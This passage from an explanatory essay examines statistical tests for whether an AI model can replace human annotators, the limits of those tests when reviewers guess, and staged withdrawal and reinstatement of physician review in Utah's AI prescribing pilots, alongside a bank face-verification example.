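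The winning rate is the share of annotators for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis, after correcting for multiple tests. The model passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so with three annotators it must beat at least two. Calderon and colleagues say that high-stakes fields can use a stricter threshold. They recommend 50 to 100 items in most cases, although a margin of 0.1 typically needs 100 to 150.

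On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some way of prompting it. The models were from 2024, so current ones would probably pass more often. Results also differed within a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour features, but they struggled with shape. An organisation should therefore test each kind of judgment separately.

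When bad items are rare, the standard version of the test can pass a machine that catches none of them. Suppose three perfect reviewers label 100 items, two of which are bad, and a machine approves everything. The machine ties with each reviewer on 98 items and loses on two. Its disadvantage is 0.02, well within even the smallest recommended margin, so it passes.

Similarly, annotators in the experiments gave 89% of a set of summaries the top score for consistency, and the only model to pass the test for consistency was a small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rarer labels more weight. An organisation can also test on equal numbers of good and bad items.

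### The AltRA-Test

The original test can't be used when different people label different items, as they do in most workplaces. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a newer version without this limitation. It needs at least three human labels for each item, but they can come from anyone.

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
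2. Measure how well the labels agree, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's, and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times. The experiments used 300 repetitions.

The null hypothesis is that the swap lowers agreement by at least a set margin. By default, the margin is a tenth of the distance between human agreement and 1, so if human agreement is 0.6, the margin is 0.04. The model passes if the drop is smaller than the margin in about 95% of the repetitions.

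Because this measure of agreement corrects for chance, the machine that approves everything would now fail. Replacing one of the three perfect reviewers with it would lower agreement from 1 to about 0.5.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. Of the models that were more accurate than the people, 88% passed with 100 items and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed. On 20 real datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. The task mattered more than the model. For example, every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none did at judging persuasiveness.

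The researchers tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on a dataset of small photographs with known answers, where people were 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when the people it relies on are good at the task.

A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the reviewers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test pooled all the annotators. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators. A platform that replaced its moderators based on the pooled result could lose a point of view it had hired people to provide.

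### Agreement with reviewers who are guessing

Both tests use human judgment as the standard, so when people do no better than chance, the result depends on the margin rather than on the detector's accuracy. Suppose three bank employees judge 100 faces by tossing coins. A perfect detector would agree with them no more often than another coin would. The detector and the extra coin would both usually pass the original test with the 0.2 margin for experts, and both would usually fail with a margin of 0.05.

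Omar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. A model that answers at random starts to pass the AltRA-Test when human agreement falls below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues also warn against comparing a model with weak annotators, and want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed.

Neither safeguard helps when reviewers agree with each other but do no better than chance. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers rejected 82% of both the right and the wrong assertions for one function. For another, they rejected only 8% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If a test set contained equal numbers of assertions like these, the programmers' agreement would be about 0.54, far above the recommended minimum, but they would reject 46% of the wrong assertions and 45% of the right ones.

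A checker that judged all of these assertions correctly would fail the AltRA-Test because adding it would lower agreement to about 0.18, while one that shared the programmers' habits would pass. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

These tests therefore suit tasks in which human judgment defines the right answer, such as deciding whether a story is moving. For questions of fact, such as whether a language model wrote the story or whether a face belongs to a real person, an organisation should measure the reviewer and the machine against known answers. Passing either test shows only that a machine can take a reviewer's place on a panel. The reviewer might still catch things the machine misses, and the expected-cost rule takes this into account.

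### Staged removal in Utah

An organisation can remove its reviewers in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that does this with an AI system that issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults send facial images and answer medical questions through Nolla Health's app, and the system chooses from a list of pre-approved treatments.

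| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample every week |

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. It covers only treatments that patients put on their skin, and excludes severe acne. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it, so a physician who finds the mistake a day later can still prevent most of the harm. Later review would help much less with a bank transfer that nobody can reverse.

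As a rule of thumb, if n items contain no errors, reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 3/n. So if physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 such patients it could be 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream. But samples of these sizes would be useless to the bank in the example above, because on average only 0.2 of the first 100 applications that its detector passed would come from an impostor, and about one of the first 500. The bank would do better to test the detector on 100 known fakes before the first stage. If it missed no more than four, the bank could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 10%.

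Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Physicians don't guess at dermatology, so this is stronger evidence than agreement with the bank's employees would be. But clinicians who see a recommendation first tend to go along with it, and the agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so at least one of the people judging the system works for its maker.

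An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, uses larger numbers. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that a random sample of about 10% gets a safety review. Counting by class is better because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

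After five months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. Physicians therefore disagreed with about one approval in eleven. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, although the state has begun an independent one. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether the physicians were right to disagree or were more cautious than necessary. Removing them at that point would have sent out many renewals that patients shouldn't have had if they were right, but would have done little harm if they were too cautious.

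Companies are also under financial pressure to move to the later stages. Dinsmore puts the price of a renewal at $4, which would pay for at most a minute or two of a physician's time. A company charging that price needs the later stages to make money, so someone else should decide when it is ready for them.

### When to bring reviewers back

The evidence that justifies removing a reviewer applies to a particular machine and mix of items. Before removing the reviewer, an organisation should decide what would invalidate that evidence.

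| What changes | How the organisation can notice | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the machine checker | The contract requires notice | Repeat the test on known items before switching |
| A new kind of attack or image generator appears | Security reports, fraud investigations | Add examples to the test at once, and use another check until the machine passes |
| The machine misses more bad items | Seeded errors, audits, later losses | Return to approval before the fact |
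| More rejected people win their appeals | Appeal records | Have people reconsider rejections of that kind |
| Bad items become more common | Confirmed cases per month | Recalculate the expected-cost rule |

The rule can supply the threshold. In the bank's example, the better reviewer breaks even when the detector misses about 7% of impostors. At a miss rate of 5%, the reviewer isn't worth keeping. If a new image generator raised the rate to 15%, the same reviewer would be worth about $62,000, assuming they could still catch 40% of the impostors the detector missed.

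To notice such a rise, the bank could run 100 known fakes through the detector every week and bring reviewers back if it missed ten or more. If the true miss rate were 5%, this test would raise a false alarm about once every eight months. If the rate rose to 15%, the test would have a more than 90% chance of raising the alarm in any given week. The bank also has to keep adding new fakes, because the old ones won't reveal a weakness to a new generator.

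Bringing back reviewers who did no better than chance achieves nothing, however badly the machine is doing. If the bank's employees can't recognise synthetic faces, the fallback should be a visit to a branch or a temporary halt to video applications. If the reviewers were skilled, the organisation has to keep enough of them in practice to be able to return to human review.

Someone must also have the authority to order the return. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which had authorised the pilot,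 declined to suspend it, saying it was "operating safely at the standard of care".

The office may well have been right, since physicians were still checking the system's work. It also gets monthly data from participating companies, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. But an office that exists partly to encourage such pilots has a reason to let them continue. A numerical threshold agreed before the pilot began would reduce disputes, and a body that didn't approve the pilot could check whether the company had crossed it.

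### Rare and catastrophic errors

The expected-cost rule works best when misses are common enough to count and each does roughly the same amount of harm. It is much less reliable when a single miss could do more harm than all the others combined.

Suppose that, besides its ordinary losses, the bank faces a small chance that an applicant it accepts will use the account in an attack costing $100 million. If this happens once in a million accepted applications, it adds $100 to the expected cost of each one. If it happens once in 100 million, it adds $1. The better reviewer costs about $6 per application, including wrong rejections. If they would catch 40% of such attackers, they would prevent an expected loss of $40 per accepted application in the first case and $0.40 in the second, so this risk alone justifies keeping them only in the first case.

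The bank can't determine from its records which case it is in. The dividing line is about one attack in 6.7 million applications, and the bank would need about 20 million applications without an attack to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. At 10,000 applications a year, that would take 2,000 years. If the first 10,000 applications include no attacks, the bank can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, a limit about 2,000 times the dividing line.

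Even those calculations assume that each application is a separate test. An attacker who finds a face that fools the detector can reuse it, so hundreds of misses may follow years without any. The detector's past average would then be a poor guide to its future losses.

The reviewer's average catch rate is just as weak a guide. A reviewer who catches 40% of ordinary impostors may catch a smaller share of the most dangerous ones, who are likely to be better prepared. The bank can test this by hiring people to attack its system as a determined criminal would. The test gives some evidence of how often the reviewer would catch such an attack, but it doesn't show how often such attacks will happen.

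The argument for removing reviewers who do no better than chance holds however much harm a miss would do. Some people would keep any reviewer when a miss could be catastrophic, because they think even a small chance of preventing it is worthwhile. But if a catastrophe is so likely or so severe that blocking items at random would be worthwhile, the organisation should block that kind of item altogether or find a check that can identify the dangerous ones.

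The bank can often limit the damage instead, for instance by capping transfers from new accounts. Reversibility, one of Ghanem's five criteria, matters more here than any measured error rate. The bank should keep a reviewer who has shown some skill on realistic attacks if an error can't be undone or contained and there are too few cases to learn from. This holds even if the expected-cost rule, applied to ordinary losses, would remove the reviewer.
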